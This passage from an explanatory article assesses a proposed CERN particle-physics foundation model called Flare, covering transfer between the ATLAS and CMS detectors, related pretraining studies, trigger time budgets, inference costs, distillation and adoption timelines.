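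Recorded events could contain the new signal too, so a network might learn to treat it as ordinary. This risk seems small for very rare signals. For example, about 500 of the 178 million jets in *Aspen Open Jets*, or one in 360,000, should come from Higgs bosons that decayed to bottom quarks. A pattern that rare would barely affect training unless the network memorised individual jets, which is more likely if a very large model sees the same data many times.

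The damage from a missed signal would depend on where the experiments used Flare. They normally keep the detector data for the events they record, so they could reconstruct those events again with other software. But they could not recover an event that Flare, or a smaller network trained to imitate it, wrongly rejected in the trigger.

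## Could one model run in several experiments?

Duncombe describes Flare as one pretrained model that can work across experiments. Published tests suggest that ATLAS and CMS could start from the same weights, but that each would have to fine-tune its own version on its own simulation. If Flare has 175 billion parameters, running it on every collision would take too much computing for either experiment, so both would probably need smaller networks trained to imitate it.

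### How ATLAS and CMS differ

| | ATLAS | CMS |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic field in the tracker | 2 tesla | 3.8 tesla |
| Electromagnetic calorimeter | lead and liquid argon, several layers deep | crystals, one layer deep |
| Magnet coil | in front of the calorimeters | behind them |
| New for the HL-LHC | silicon tracker, forward timing detector | silicon tracker, finely divided endcap calorimeter |
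| Tracks in the HL-LHC hardware trigger | no | yes |
| Usual radius of wide jets | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Reconstruction software | Athena | CMSSW |

A 20 GeV particle follows a curve with a radius of 17.5 metres in CMS and 33 metres in ATLAS. A network that had learned the relation between curvature and momentum from CMS hits would therefore assign the ATLAS particle 38 GeV. Calorimeter signals also differ, because CMS records one energy per crystal for a photon, while ATLAS also measures how the energy is spread over the layers.

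Most of these differences disappear once software has turned the signals into particles, which is why OmniLearned could learn from ATLAS and CMS jets together. But each experiment still has its own thresholds, typical errors and file formats. CMS also produces one particle list for the whole event, while ATLAS uses particle flow mainly for jets and missing momentum and reconstructs electrons and muons separately.

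Flare's jet model should therefore move between experiments fairly easily, but a model that starts from hits would need much more adaptation. Li and colleagues write that their hit-level model must be tested on other detectors before anyone can judge how general it is. Even a model used only by CMS would have to adapt in 2030 to a new endcap calorimeter, which will add precise timing and many more hits per event, as Redjeb (2026) explains in *TICL*.

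### MLPF on two proposed detectors

The most relevant test so far used MLPF, the network that reconstructs particles from tracks and clusters. In a 2025 study, Mokhtar and colleagues pretrained it on about 22 million simulated electron–positron collisions in a proposed detector called CLICdet. They then fine-tuned all its weights for CLD, a detector with half CLICdet's magnetic field, a wider tracker and a thinner hadronic calorimeter.

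Before fine-tuning, the pretrained network did badly on CLD, with a loss of 13.8. Fine-tuning on only 100 CLD events reduced the loss to 3.8, compared with 5.6 for a network trained from scratch. The table shows how many CLD events each version needed to reach the same result.

| Result | Pretrained on CLICdet | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Same loss | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Similar accuracy for individual particles | 100,000 | 4 million |
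| Jets and missing momentum about as precise as with conventional particle flow | 100,000 | at least 1 million |

With 100,000 CLD events, the pretrained network measured jets 30% more precisely than the one trained from scratch, but with 4 million there was no difference. As with jet taggers, pretraining mainly reduced the amount of training data needed.

ATLAS and CMS would be a harder test than CLICdet and CLD. CLD is based on CLICdet, and the two detectors have the same type of tracker and the same absorber materials. The collisions used in the test also had no pileup.

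### Simulated showers on a common grid

CaloDiT-2 is a network that simulates calorimeter showers, a task that normally takes a lot of computing with Geant4. Raikwar, Piórczynski and colleagues (2025) pretrained it on 900,000 photon showers from each of four detectors in *A Generalisable Generative Model for Multi-Detector Calorimeter Simulation*.

A virtual cylinder around the incoming photon's path, divided into 6,480 small cells, gives all the showers the same format. The network receives the photon's energy and direction and a code for the detector, with one code left free for a new detector. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps until a shower remains.

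Raikwar and colleagues then adapted it to ALLEGRO, a proposed detector with a quite different calorimeter made of lead and liquid argon. After 5,000 training steps on 1,000 ALLEGRO showers, the adapted model was as accurate as a network trained from scratch for 50,000 steps on 25,000 showers. Including a later step that speeds up the network, adaptation took a twentieth of the training time, or hours instead of days. They expect a network trained from scratch might eventually do better with enough data.

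The test covered only photons in the central part of the electromagnetic calorimeter. Raikwar and colleagues also checked the showers on the virtual grid before converting them into signals in the detector's real cells.

Flare could reuse the detector code, but the common grid would be harder to use for reconstruction. Geant4 records exactly where each energy deposit occurred, so a program can sort the deposits into any grid. A real calorimeter measures only the total energy in each of its own cells, which are larger than those of the virtual grid.

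### From jets to neutrinos

Krzmanc, Mikuni and colleagues (2026) tried a much bigger change in *Cross-Domain Transfer with Particle Physics Foundation Models*. They took OmniLearned and ParticleViT, both pretrained on jets, and fine-tuned them on simulated events from MINERvA, an American experiment in which neutrinos of a few GeV hit atomic nuclei. The tasks were to estimate the visible energy of the particles produced and to recognise events with pions.

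The pretrained networks reached a lower loss than those without pretraining for the same amount of computing, but after full training on 6 million events they were only marginally better at recognising pions. Pretraining made OmniLearned's energy estimates more precise in the events where the neutrino transferred the least momentum, but hardly changed ParticleViT's. The input was again a list of at most 33 reconstructed objects per event, so the study doesn't test transfer between hits.

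Krzmanc and colleagues also tried BERT, a network pretrained on text. Its final accuracy at recognising pions was the same with and without that pretraining, so Flare might gain little from starting with the weights of a Mistral language model. But the version of BERT they tested had only 4.4 million parameters, and an earlier study of language models applied to maps of the universe found a clearer benefit.

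### Comparing detectors that do not exist yet

These results support CERN's aim of using Flare to evaluate future detector designs, at least for early comparisons. Designers could fine-tune the model on a simulation of each new layout, rather than retune the hundreds of settings in conventional particle flow, and then measure how precisely the model reconstructs jets.

If simulating one collision takes two minutes on one processor core, 1,000 cores can simulate 100,000 collisions in about three hours, or a million in about a day and a half. Simulating 50 layouts would then take about one week with 100,000 collisions per layout, or ten weeks with a million.

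Pretraining could favour familiar layouts. Suppose two designs are equally good, but only one resembles the detectors used in pretraining. If pretraining helped that design as much as it helped CLD and didn't help the other at all, its jets would look 30% more precise after 100,000 events, but the difference would disappear after 4 million. Designers could reduce this bias by pretraining on many varied layouts, then training fully on the few best candidates.

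MLPF also needs tracks and clusters, so designers would still have to adjust the programs that produce them. A version of Flare that started from hits could avoid this work, but it would probably need more fine-tuning for each layout.

### How much time is there for each collision?

The hardware and software triggers have to keep up with the collisions as they happen, while full, offline reconstruction processes only the recorded events.

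| | ATLAS before 2026 shutdown | ATLAS at HL-LHC | CMS before 2026 shutdown | CMS at HL-LHC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the hardware trigger | 2.5 µs | 10 µs | 4 µs | 12.5 µs |
| Events per second into the software trigger | 100,000 | 1 million | 100,000 | 750,000 |
| Events recorded per second | 3,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 (design value) | 7,500 |

The HL-LHC figures come from Wengler (2025), *The upgrade of the ATLAS Trigger and Data Acquisition system*, and Tomei (2022), *The High-Level Trigger for the CMS Phase-2 Upgrade*. The CMS column assumes 200 collisions per crossing.

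Software triggers have more time per event because many processors work in parallel. *Level-1 Trigger and Scouting with Phase-2 Upgraded CMS Detector for HL-LHC* (Rekovic, 2025) gives a time of about 100 milliseconds per event in CMS. *L1Calo Phase-1 Upgrade* (Schmitt) reports that ATLAS used about 60,000 processor cores, which allows an average of 0.6 seconds of one core's time per event.

For the HL-LHC, Tomei measured 5.3 seconds per event with a simplified set of selections and expected the full set to take 50% longer. The planned computing power allows just under 4 seconds on the same type of processor, so the software had to become about twice as fast. Tracking took 40% of the 5.3 seconds and the new endcap calorimeter 38%, while particle flow took only 1.5%. Flare would therefore save little trigger time unless it also replaced tracking and clustering.

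Offline reconstruction has no fixed time limit, but the experiments have to pay for the computing. The conventional program for CMS at the HL-LHC takes tens of seconds per event, according to CERN's *The Real-time Reconstruction Revolution*.

### What would 175 billion parameters cost to run?

A finished network needs about two operations per parameter for each token. For one event of 5,000 tracks and clusters, a 175-billion-parameter Flare would need

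$$2 \times 175 \times 10^9 \times 5{,}000 = 1.75 \times 10^{15}$$

operations. At the speed used for the training estimates, about $4.6 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, an Nvidia H200 chip would take 3.8 seconds. The table shows how many such chips CMS would need to keep up with the HL-LHC.

| Input for one event | Tokens | Time on one H200 | Chips for recorded events | Chips for the software trigger |
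|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles in five jets | 250 | 0.19 s | 1,400 | 140,000 |
| Tracks and clusters | 5,000 | 3.8 s | 28,000 | 2.8 million |
| Tracker hits | 100,000 | 76 s | 570,000 | 57 million |

Attention would more than double the figures in the last row. The model is far too slow for the hardware trigger, since even one jet would take about 3,000 times the 12.5 microseconds available.

Renting 2.8 million chips for the software trigger at 2.50 dollars an hour each would cost 7 million dollars an hour. Tomei's estimates put the price of the whole CMS trigger farm below 37 million francs.

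Offline use is less far-fetched. Processing an event with 5,000 tracks and clusters would cost about 0.26 cents, roughly 16 times as much as 30 seconds on an ordinary processor core at two cents an hour. If CMS recorded collisions for six million seconds a year, processing all of that year's collisions once would cost about 120 million dollars. Simulated events would add to that cost, and CMS would still have to run its tracking and clustering programs first.

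If Flare used as small a share of its parameters for each token as Mistral's largest third-generation model does, it would need 0.23 seconds per event and cost about as much as the conventional program. The software trigger would still need over 170,000 chips.

### Smaller networks that imitate Flare

Distillation is the most likely way to reduce the running cost. A large network, the teacher, processes many events, and a smaller one, the student, learns to reproduce its answers. For jet tagging, the student can minimise

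$$L = -\sum_c p_c^{\text{teacher}} \log p_c^{\text{student}}$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that each network gives to jet type $c$. Simulation labels a jet simply as a bottom jet, but the teacher might give 70% for bottom, 25% for charm and 5% for light. The student thus also learns which jets are ambiguous. The teacher can label recorded collisions as well, although the student will copy its mistakes.

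If CMS had 1,000 H200 GPUs for this task, each would have to process 750 events a second in the software trigger. With 5,000 tokens per event, the student could have about 60 million parameters, nearly 3,000 times fewer than the teacher. A student that processed recorded events instead could have about 6 billion. These are upper limits, because small networks often use a GPU less efficiently.

A 60-million-parameter student would be about the size of Mokhtar and colleagues' MLPF network, so Flare's developers would have to show that the student does better than a network of that size trained directly on simulation. The student might also lose the broad latent representation that Pierini hopes to use in every analysis, unless it were trained to reproduce that too.

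Raikwar and colleagues used another kind of distillation, which reduces the number of steps instead of the size of the network. It cut CaloDiT-2 from 32 steps to one. The time per shower fell from 6.3 seconds to 0.1 seconds on a processor core and from 172 to 2.9 milliseconds on a GPU, but the showers became somewhat less accurate. This method would help if Flare simulated showers, but a network like MLPF already needs only one pass.

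### How would an experiment adopt Flare?

Developers usually start by comparing a new algorithm with the existing one in full simulation. They then build the new one into the experiment's software, run both versions on recorded collisions, and measure speed and memory use. Other physicists check the effect on their analyses and repeat the calibrations. If the collaboration approves the change, it normally introduces the algorithm at the start of a data-taking period or when reprocessing older data.

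Getting a neural network into regular use at an experiment can take years. Pata and colleagues presented MLPF in 2021, and CMS published its test of the network on real collisions in 2026 but still doesn't use it regularly. CMS plans to use more machine learning in simulation and reconstruction at the HL-LHC, so it should be open to proposals like Flare.

Existing methods are also improving. ATLAS planned special hardware to find tracks for its software trigger, but Wengler reports that the experiment dropped the plan after reconstruction became much faster and processors more energy-efficient. ATLAS is buying its standard computing hardware as late as possible, which leaves some room for new methods. CMS has had GPUs in its trigger farm since 2022.

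The HL-LHC is due to start in 2030, and its first two data-taking periods are due to run until 2041 (Filimonov, 2025). CERN and Mistral have published no timetable for Flare. If work began in early 2027 and took the three years that Wuchterl estimated for the 2025 proposal, Flare would be ready just as the collider restarts. Another five years of testing, about as long as MLPF has taken so far, would delay regular use until 2035.

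Missing the start would matter less for offline reconstruction because the experiments can reprocess stored events. A jet tagger from Flare's first phase could also be ready earlier, since it would take the same place in the existing software as GN2 or UParT.
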